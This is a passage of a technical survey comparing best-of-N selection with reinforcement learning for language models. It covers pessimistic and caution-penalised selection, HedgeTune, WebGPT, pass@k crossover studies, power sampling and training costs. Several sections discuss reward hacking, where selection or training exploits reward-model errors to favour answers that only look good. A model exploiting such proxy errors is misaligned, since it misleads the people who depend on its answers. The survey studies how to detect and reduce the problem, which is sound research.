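In the earlier example, the reward model misjudges its top 0.1% of answers, and best-of-N almost always fails at N = 5,000. Choosing at random from the top 5% instead (M = 20) returns a good answer 98% of the time at that N, because only 2% of the answers in that group are misjudged.

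The result depends on M just as best-of-N depends on N. With M = 1,000 and a very large pool, the method would return almost only the misjudged answers. A small M, however, limits performance when the reward model is good. At M = 16, the win rate against a fresh sample can't exceed 96.9%, while best-of-64 with a perfect reward model reaches 98.5%.

Sriraman and Block support the method with proofs rather than experiments. They prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than their method when win rate is the goal, but they expect plain best-of-N to remain the dominant choice wherever a decline at large N isn't a concern. Their variant needs no extra model and no labels beyond those used to choose M, so testing it would take few resources.

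### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Both of those methods treat all high scores alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify which high scores to distrust. They assume that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from, and they measure unfamiliarity with a second network:

1. The generator answers a set of ordinary prompts. Nobody needs to label the answers.
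2. The frozen reward model reads each answer, and the program records the activity of one of its internal layers.
3. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce that activity from the same text.
4. For a new question, the program subtracts a multiple of the predictor's error from each candidate's reward and returns the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor should be accurate on typical answers and inaccurate on strange ones, so its error serves as a penalty, which Yu and colleagues call caution. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states where a predictor's error is high.

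Yu and colleagues sampled N answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with N from 1 to 512, and scored them with OASST. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on three benchmarks. BigBench-Hard, the furthest from the training data, covers many kinds of reasoning besides mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

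| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Comparing peak accuracies addresses the objection about tuning, because the peak for the reward alone is the accuracy of best-of-N with an ideal N. On GSM8K, the combined score beats that peak by 3.3 points, more than the margins of error. On the other two benchmarks, its lead is within the margins.

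Caution alone, which ignores the reward and picks the most typical-looking answer, did better than the combined score on those two benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, OASST's top choice among 512 answers was almost never correct, so mixing in its score made the results worse. Caution at a fixed strength can reduce a bad reward model's influence but can't remove it.

OASST's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 for one word problem was long and wrong, and it didn't give its final number in the format the prompt required. The combined score ranked it 996th. On another problem, the combined score moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues take these examples as evidence that the penalty helps reject answers that only look thorough. But some of the gain may come from choosing answers in the expected format, and format matters less when a person reads the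 answers.

The method was fairly robust to the strength of the caution penalty. A weight of 0 uses only the reward, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. The predictor's target mattered more. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's internal layer, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

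Larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78–80%, compared with 81–82%). Yu and colleagues explain that a very accurate predictor also reproduces the reward model's activity on strange answers, so it no longer detects that they are strange.

These results come from one generator and mostly concern one weak reward model, OASST. It did better here than two Skywork models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, but in experiments by Schweisthal and colleagues, a larger Skywork model did far better than OASST with a closely related generator. Replacing OASST might therefore help more than correcting it, and the benefit of caution with a strong reward model is still unclear. The penalty also applies to unusually good answers as well as unusually misleading ones, since both are unfamiliar.

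Caution requires access to the reward model's internal layers, which a hosted service may not provide. For each candidate, it adds about as much computation as scoring does, which is usually much less than generation takes.

### Adapting to the tail of the scores

A fixed amount of pessimism is too much for some prompts and too little for others. *Best-of-Tails* sets the amount for each prompt based on the candidates' scores.

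It estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is with the Hill estimator, a statistical method from 1975. The estimator divides each of the k highest scores by the score ranked k+1, then averages the logarithms of the results. If the top three scores are 8, 4 and 3 and the fourth is 2, the average is 0.83, which indicates a very heavy tail. If the top three are 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 and the fourth is still 2, the average is 0.09, which indicates a light tail.

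The program then chooses among the candidates with a penalty based on the Tsallis divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence and the χ² divergence behind InferenceTimePessimism. Selection becomes more optimistic, as in best-of-N, when the tail is light, and more pessimistic when it is heavy. *Best-of-Tails* reports that this method consistently outperformed best-of-N and several methods with fixed pessimism on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, with several generators and reward models.

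The approach needs no labels or extra network, but its estimate is noisy when the pool is small, because a small pool contains few extreme scores. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of top scores used. With eight top scores, it is about a third of the estimate.

The other weak point is that the answers in the tail of the scores could be overrated wrong answers or correct ones, as Yano and colleagues' theory implies. The scores alone look the same in both cases, so pessimism would sometimes discard the reward model's most reliable judgments.

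### Choosing N from labelled answers

With some measurements of true quality, a developer can look for the best N directly. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, does this with a single set of answers:

1. The developer collects answers that have both a proxy reward and a true reward, for instance from an expensive judge.
2. The program replaces each proxy reward with its rank u, between 0 and 1.
3. For any trial value of N, it weights the answers by N·u^(N−1), the factor by which best-of-N would change their probability, and computes the slope of true reward with respect to N.
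4. It searches for the N at which the slope is zero and rounds it to a whole number.

The search reuses the same answers for every N, so it requires no new sampling. Other versions of the procedure find the mean pool size for Best-of-Poisson, or the temperature for soft best-of-N at a given N.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except on the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N at the chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N for N of about 50 or more.

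A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, a gold reward model trained on human preferences, and proxies with 44 million parameters. The proxies learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where best-of-N showed reward hacking, the procedure found the N with the highest true reward, and soft best-of-N reached its peak without the later decline. Where the proxy always opposed the true reward, the best temperature was one that ignored the scores, which is equivalent to returning a single sample, so calibration can also show when selection should not be used.

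This test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million gold scores. A developer who pays people for labels will have far fewer, and the weighting reduces their effective number further. At N = 64, nearly all the weight falls on the top few percent of answers, so a thousand labelled answers give only about as much precision as 31 equally weighted ones. The equivalent number is about 121 at N = 16 and 8 at N = 256. With 31 answers and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 7 points. Several of the declines on GSM8K in the previous section were only 1 or 2 points, which is far too small to detect this way.

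A zero slope also doesn't guarantee a maximum. HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, which holds only under an extra condition, as shown earlier. If true reward falls and then rises again, HedgeTune could pick the worst N. Checking the estimated reward at several values of N would reveal this. Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good value when no gold reward is available. HedgeTune's main advantage over such a search is therefore convenience, especially for settings like temperature that can take any value.

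Using the same N for every prompt is also a compromise. A difficult question may require many samples to get even one good answer, but on an easy question that many samples only give the reward model more chances to make a mistake.

### Combining scores with different errors

Another approach is to average the scores of several reward models, so that selection depends less on one model's mistakes. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, averaging four reward models with independent errors of the same size would raise the expected quality of best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.58. If half the variance of the errors were common to all four, it would rise only to 1.39, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.44.

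The benefit therefore depends more on how much the models' errors differ than on how many models are used. Iyengar's results with repeated judgments, described earlier, are consistent with this. Combining verifiers doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since Weaver beat the judges on only one of Iyengar's two benchmarks.

The caution experiments can also be read as a test of combining two scores. The mixture beat both scores on their own on GSM8K, but not on the other benchmarks. A fixed mixture helps only if each score is informative on the task, which the developer has to check with some labelled answers.

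A second score can also come from comparing the candidates with each other, which requires no new reward model or labels. Answers that resemble many others in the pool are less likely to be freak cases. A 2024 method by Jinnai and colleagues compares candidates in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Yu and colleagues object that its computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and 512 make about 131,000. Agreement also reflects how often the generator gives an answer, so it can't help when the most common answer is wrong.

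### When no candidate is good enough

All of these methods return an answer even when every candidate is bad. A program can avoid this by setting a minimum standard and, if no candidate meets it, returning nothing or passing the question to a person.

The verifier must be stricter when there are more candidates. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers. If all 16 candidates are wrong, it accepts at least one of them 81% of the time, so the program usually returns a wrong answer when it should return none. To keep that rate at 5%, the verifier can accept only about one in 310 wrong answers. For 64 candidates, the limit is about one in 1,250.

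A stricter standard also rejects more correct answers. The table continues the earlier example, in which the generator is right 10% of the time and the pool holds 16 answers. The strict verifier's acceptance rates are invented for illustration.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 90% | 30% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 10% | 0.32% |
| Program returns a correct answer | 48% | 38% |
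| Program returns a wrong answer | 48% | 4% |
| Program returns nothing | 4% | 59% |

The strict verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers and more than nine-tenths of the wrong ones. This trade-off is good for medical advice but probably not for suggesting essay titles. Accuracy over all questions doesn't show the benefit, because it counts unanswered questions as failures.

An ordinary reward model can't supply such a standard by itself, because its scores aren't comparable across prompts. The developer also needs examples that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and enough of them to measure very low rates of false acceptance.

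If the system must answer, the pool of candidate answers has to improve. A program could put its highest-scoring answers into the prompt as examples and sample again, which changes what the generator is likely to write without changing its weights. If this raised the share of good answers from 1% to 5%, the chance of getting at least one good answer among 16 new samples would rise from 15% to 56%. But the program picks the examples using the same reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates long or confident answers, the second pool will contain more of them.

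## Experiments that compare selection with training

Selection and reinforcement learning can use the same generator and the same reward model. In a fair comparison, people judge the answers that both methods produce for the same questions. OpenAI ran such an experiment in 2021.

### Selection and reinforcement learning in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The models could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages before writing a paragraph-length answer with references. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

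The researchers first trained the generator on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with PPO and a KL penalty, and separately for best-of-N, with N set to 4, 16 or 64.

With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the demonstration-trained model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so selection improved the score more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. Running best-of-N on the reinforcement-trained model was little better than running it on the demonstration-trained model.

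Best-of-64 would win 98.5% of the time if the reward model were perfect and the raters always agreed with it. Errors in the reward model and disagreement among the raters account for the gap between that figure and the observed 68%.

Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons why selection did better:

- Best-of-64 uses much more computation per question.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model scores each attempt after the search has succeeded or failed.
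- The reward model learned mostly from answers by the demonstration-trained model and by best-of-N, so it may have been harder for best-of-N to exploit than for reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning has settings that need tuning, and best-of-N does not.

The reward model's training data is probably not enough to explain WebGPT's result. In later gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward models also learned only from the original generator's answers, yet reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-N. The advantages of making many browsing attempts and needing no tuning are more specific to WebGPT.

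Nakano and colleagues offer two reasons why combining the methods added so little. Both methods optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize. Reinforcement learning also makes the language model's answers less varied, so best-of-N has less to choose from.

They also warn that a poorly tuned baseline would have exaggerated the benefit of reinforcement training. Carefully tuning the demonstration-trained model, including its sampling temperature, closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement-trained model.

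The final system used best-of-64 without reinforcement learning, and raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The task suited selection because the model could only search and follow links, so discarded attempts changed nothing on the web. Reinforcement learning was still somewhat useful for anyone who could run only one attempt per question.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

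Many later comparisons use mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this check instead of a reward model. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They compared trained models with their base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They sampled up to hundreds of answers per problem and measured pass@k.

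The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Two invented problems show how the curves can cross. On problem A, the original model is right 20% of the time and the trained model 90%. On problem B, the original model is right 2% of the time and the trained model is never right.

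| k | Original model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

After training, the model solves A far more reliably but no longer solves B, which it occasionally solved before. Yue and colleagues found both changes in real models. Training increased the number of problems with accuracy close to 100%, but also the number with an accuracy of 0. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

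A model given enough attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which would inflate pass@k. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, so programming problems are a further check, and the curves there looked similar.

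The claim that training produces only reasoning the original model could already produce has weaker support. In one test cited as evidence, the original model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but the test covered only two competition problems, with 16 answers each.

### What the crossover means for selection

Pass@k is the accuracy that a perfect selector would reach, and Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure practical usefulness. On one set of competition problems, the original model's pass@256 was about 43 points higher than the trained model's accuracy with one answer, so selecting among 256 of the original model's answers could have beaten training by at most that much.

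Selection could lose its entire advantage over training if the selector makes mistakes. Suppose the verifier from the earlier examples, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, chooses among the original model's answers to problems A and B. However many answers are sampled, the chosen ones would be correct at most 69% of the time on A and 16% on B. The average is 42%, below the 45% that the trained model achieves with one answer.

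The crossover can also occur at too large a k to be useful. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning for k up to 16. The trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead throughout, while the lead narrowed for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, whose curves often cross at larger k, but a service that draws 16 answers per question would not reach the crossover.

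Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and tested the original and trained models on two sets of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, the original model's pass@16, which is the accuracy a perfect selector would reach by choosing among 16 answers, was 82.9%, while the trained model got 84.4% with a single answer. On 120 harder problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, the original model's pass@16 was 30.0% and the trained model's single-answer accuracy was 19.3%. Selection among 16 answers could therefore have beaten training on AIME with a good enough selector, but not on MATH-500.

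Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its pass@k was well above the original Qwen model's at every k they tested. The distinction matters because many models sold or published as "reasoning models" learned by distillation.

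### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely answers more likely, a sampling procedure might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing answers from the power distribution, in which an answer's probability is proportional to

p(y|x)^α, with α = 4

where p is the original model's probability. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the original model, it is 16 times as probable under the power distribution.

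Sampling each token at a low temperature also favours likely text, but it isn't equivalent, because it doesn't account for what comes later. Suppose a model starts with "A" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation, and with "B" 60% of the time, followed by either of two equally likely continuations. The three complete answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The power distribution starts with "A" 61% of the time, because "A" leads to the most likely complete answer. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent starts with "A" only 16% of the time.

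Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, raised to the power α and corrected for how likely the model was to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio.
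4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

This power sampling uses no reward model or answer checker, so it tests whether extra computation at inference can replace training, but not whether selection by a reward model can. In the earlier formulas, it targets the optimum of reinforcement learning when the reward is the model's own log-probability and τ is 1/(α − 1), which is one third here.

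Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same problem against each other. They trained the GRPO models on MATH. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
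| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO for both Qwen models, but lowering the sampling temperature, which takes no extra compute, was enough to get most of its gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling beat GRPO for Phi, but GRPO barely improved on the original Phi model, so this is weak evidence that sampling can replace successful training.

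Power sampling beat GRPO with all three models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The GRPO models had trained on mathematics, not programming, and for Phi that training reduced HumanEval accuracy from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also scored slightly higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, but this doesn't show how inference methods compare with RLHF or DPO on open-ended questions, because the GRPO models hadn't trained on human preferences.

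### The 2026 tests of power sampling

Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with stronger models trained with reinforcement learning. They sampled the original models at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline was already somewhat sharpened. The last column gives the share of reinforcement learning's improvement on MATH-500 that power sampling achieved.

| Original model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning | Share of the gain |
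|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% |

Power sampling raised single-answer accuracy by 2 to 4 points for all three models, while training raised it by about 13. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved slightly fewer problems using power sampling than using ordinary sampling (400 against 408), so its gain in accuracy came from solving the same problems more consistently.

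On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. With Qwen3-8B-Base it scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems, compared with 20.0% for ordinary sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning. With the 4-billion-parameter model it scored higher than ordinary sampling on the 2025 problems, but not higher than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time. Power sampling also raised the share of long answers that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

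One objection is that Zhang and colleagues allowed much longer answers than Karan and Du did, up to 8,192 tokens, but kept the same 16 blocks and ten attempts per block. Each block could therefore be more than twice as long, and Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more attempts. More sampling might improve the results on AIME, but it would also require more computation, and on MATH-500 the method still trails reinforcement learning by about 10 points.

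Zhang and colleagues also combined the original model with the trained 4-billion-parameter model. The original model generated the text, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models had different most likely next tokens. There, the program used the trained model's token. On AIME, this recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Using the original model's most likely token at those positions instead, after the same opening word, recovered about half. Power sampling favours text to which the original model already assigns high probability, so it cannot reliably find the choices that training added.

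Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned whether these methods sample from the power distribution. The log-probabilities of two long passages can easily differ by 10 nats or more, and with α = 4, a gap of 10 nats makes one passage e^40 times as probable as the other under the power distribution. In their diagnostics, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm soon behaved like a simple search that keeps whichever version is more probable.

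If so, ordinary best-of-N should work about as well with the model's own probability as the score. Talwar and colleagues tested this against Power-SMC, a later method that keeps a population of partial answers and repeatedly copies the promising ones. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1% and Power-SMC 70.6%. Best-of-16 by average log-probability per token scored 67.2%. A blockwise version, which kept the four most probable partial answers every 64 tokens and copied them, scored 70.0%.

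The blockwise version therefore recovered nearly all of the gain on MATH-500. On GPQA, the science benchmark, it did worse than Power-SMC with all three models, although plain best-of-16 did slightly better there. The differences on GPQA were mostly 1 to 3 points, too small to rank the methods with confidence. The table also covers Power-SMC rather than Karan and Du's original algorithm, and the evidence about the original comes from the diagnostics. Still, the results suggest that power sampling is mainly a way of selecting outputs by the generator's own probability.

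### General models with 256 samples

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, extended the comparison to larger models. They drew up to 256 samples per question from general-purpose models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared the results with those of models trained for reasoning. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA and a programming benchmark. The methods included majority voting, best-of-N and repeated revision. None used a separately trained reward model, and when a method needed a judge, the model judged its own answers.

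Even with 256 samples, the general models were less accurate than the reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for instance, was less accurate than a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. General models were competitive only when very little inference compute was used. Majority voting was usually the best inference method, and more complicated methods rarely justified the compute they required.

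Wang and colleagues call this plateau a "reasoning floor" that general models can't get past however much computation they use. The experiment supports that conclusion only for the selectors it tested, which were weak. If a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the correct answer is almost certain to appear among 256 samples, but it wins the vote only about 1% of the time. A good verifier might have found many correct answers that voting missed.

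The type of training also matters, because most of the reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raises pass@k even at large k. The general models were therefore being compared with models that had learned skills from a stronger one. The result is good evidence that voting and self-judgment can't replace such training, but weaker evidence about how best-of-N compares with reinforcement learning when both start from the same model and use the same reward.

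### When training becomes cheaper

Training costs a lot once, while selection costs a little more on every question. To compare them, let one answer from the original generator cost 1 unit, and let scoring it cost s. Training costs F units in total, and the trained model then gives one answer per question at a cost of ℓ. After Q questions, the total costs are

selection: Q · N · (1 + s)

training: F + Q · ℓ

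They are equal at

Q* = F / (N · (1 + s) − ℓ)

Beyond Q* questions, training is cheaper. The cost of building the reward model doesn't appear because both methods need one.

Suppose training uses 100,000 prompts with 16 answers each, and generating, scoring and learning from each answer takes 5 units of compute in total. F is then 8 million. Suppose also that scoring an answer takes a tenth as much compute as generating it, so s = 0.1.

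| N | Q* if trained answers are equally long | Q* if trained answers are twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 million | 3.3 million |
| 16 | 482,000 | 513,000 |
| 64 | 115,000 | 117,000 |
| 10,000 | 727 | 727 |

Training can make a model's answers longer, as the column for longer answers assumes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on AIME, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the original model. The difference matters mainly when N is small. If the trained model's answers were three times as long, best-of-2 would use less compute however many prompts the model answered.

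A service that answers a million questions a day would reach the break-even point for best-of-16 in about twelve hours, while a company tool that answers 200 a day would take more than six years. The bottom row matters when selection has to match heavy training. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues' estimate that N might have to be as large as 10,000 to compete with trained models. At that size, training breaks even almost at once.

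Karan and Du make a similar calculation with their own settings. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so GRPO with eight answers per problem generates about as many tokens in one pass through its training set as power sampling does in answering the same number of questions. They count only generated tokens. Including the computation for updating the weights would raise the break-even number of questions, as would using 16 answers per problem, which is more typical for GRPO.

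The formula assumes that one training run is enough. Failed runs and searches for good settings increase F. If the developer changes the reward every month and retrains each time, the service must handle Q* questions every month for training to stay cheaper. The formula also assumes that both methods give equally good answers, but selection did better in WebGPT, and training did better in the tests of power sampling on MATH-500.

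### Giving more samples to the prompts that need them

Selection becomes cheaper if easy questions use fewer samples. Raman and colleagues developed a method for this, first called ABoN and later AdaBoN, which divides a fixed budget among a batch of prompts:

1. The generator writes a small, equal number of answers to every prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. For each prompt, the program estimates the distribution of scores by smoothing the ones it has seen.
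3. From this estimate, it calculates how much one more sample would be expected to raise the highest score.
4. It assigns the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

Step 4 gives the best division under the estimated distributions, because each extra sample for a prompt is expected to add no more than the one before. Only the gain in score counts, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's scores have a different zero point for each prompt.

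Raman and colleagues illustrate the benefit of shifting samples to unsolved prompts with an example of two prompts and 50 samples. A sample succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on the other. Drawing 25 samples for each solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing 10 for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

They tested the method on prompts from AlpacaEval, using 12 combinations of generators and reward models. It consistently achieved higher reward than dividing the same budget equally, and was competitive with equal division of a 20% larger budget. In the cost example, a saving of that size would raise the break-even point for best-of-16 from 482,000 questions to about 585,000. The method adds little delay because it can generate all the samples in each of its two stages in parallel.

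However, the measure of success was the proxy reward. The method draws extra samples for prompts where the highest score still seems likely to rise, but it cannot distinguish a heavy tail of scoring errors from a supply of better answers. It may therefore increase reward hacking on some prompts. Testing this would require an independent measure of quality.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

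A developer can also use selection during training, then generate only one answer per question once the model is deployed. The simplest way, described in the first section, is to fine-tune the generator on the answers that best-of-N selects. BOND, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, instead trains the model to match the whole distribution of answers that best-of-N produces.

By the earlier derivation, that distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning when τ is 1/(N−1) and the reward is log u, where u is the answer's rank. The program can estimate u by drawing some answers from the original generator and counting how many score lower. With 16 answers, the estimate is crude for the highest-ranked answers, because an answer at the 97th percentile and one at the 99.99th will usually both score higher than all 16.

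Repeating the process with a small N avoids this difficulty. If a model perfectly imitates best-of-2, the probability that its answer ranks below u is u². Applying best-of-2 to that model's answers lowers the probability to u⁴, the same as best-of-4 on the original generator. Ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024, with only two samples per prompt needed in each round. Real training is imperfect, and errors can build up from round to round.

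A model trained to imitate best-of-N selection learns its mistakes along with its good choices. If best-of-1,024 picks answers that the reward model overrates, a model that imitates it well will produce such answers in a single attempt. The developer also can no longer lower N after training.

Training a model to match a target distribution can expose problems with the target that sampling had hidden. Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA. With the base version of the same model, training collapsed into very short answers. The power distribution favours short texts because they contain fewer tokens and so tend to have higher total probability. The sampling methods had avoided this problem only because they never came close to the power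 distribution.

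## What training changes in the model and selection does not

Training changes the model that answers every later question. Researchers have found that a trained model's answers become more alike, which gives a selector less variety to choose from, and that its behaviour can shift on tasks the training never covered.

### The branching factor

A model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how widely this tree branches. They take the entropy H of the model's distribution over answers, in nats, divide it by the answer's length T in tokens, and exponentiate:

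B = exp(H/T)

B is the branching factor. A model that always chose evenly among 12 tokens would have a B of 12. A model that gave one token a probability of 95% and another 5% would have a B of about 1.2.

Yang and colleagues estimated B from 50 answers per prompt, mainly with Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. They compared base models with versions aligned through instruction tuning and RLHF. Alignment lowered B by a factor of 2 to 5 over whole answers, and by as much as a factor of 10 at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. If B stayed at those values for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 plausible openings and the aligned model two or three.

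B also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models. To separate this from the effect of alignment, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let the model continue. B jumped and then fell again in both base and aligned models. Models therefore narrow their own choices as they write, and alignment makes them start from a lower B.

A few words can produce much of the effect. In another test, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, and a small aligned model supplied a single word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and B dropped soon afterwards. This suggests that the base model could already write in the predictable style of an aligned model, and that alignment makes it do so by default.

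### What a narrow pool costs a selector

The gain from selection depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Suppose a base model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a trained model's answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The table uses the same normal distributions as the earlier example of the winner's curse. The faulty reward model adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.

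| N | Base model, perfect reward model | Trained model, perfect reward model | Base model, faulty reward model | Trained model, faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.20 |

With a perfect reward model, best-of-16 adds 0.53 to the trained model's quality. With the faulty one it adds only 0.15, because quality accounts for 8% of the variation in the trained model's scores and selection mostly follows the reward model's errors. The trained model is still better at N = 4, but the base model overtakes it by N = 16. This fits the WebGPT result of Nakano and colleagues, where best-of-N added little to a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

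Raising the temperature doesn't easily widen the pool of candidate outputs from an aligned model. Yang and colleagues tested models on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, using both default and looser sampling settings. With the looser settings, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the aligned version. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the aligned model having few plausible alternatives for the looser settings to admit. Accuracy fell more in a smaller aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

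They also conclude that extra votes add little once B is low, because accuracy under a 16-way majority vote varied less between repeated trials for aligned models. The standard deviation was 5.1 points for the aligned 70-billion-parameter model and 9.2 for its base version. This is only indirect evidence about how much accuracy extra votes add. B was also not the only influence on the variation, since the base 70-billion-parameter model and the aligned 8-billion-parameter model had the same B in this test, 1.31, but standard deviations of 9.2 and 12.9 points.

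### Which training steps narrow the answers

Preference training has a built-in tendency to narrow the output. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry rewards that fit these choices differ by log(p/(1−p)). Putting that gap into the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the original odds of A against B by

(p/(1−p))^(1/τ)

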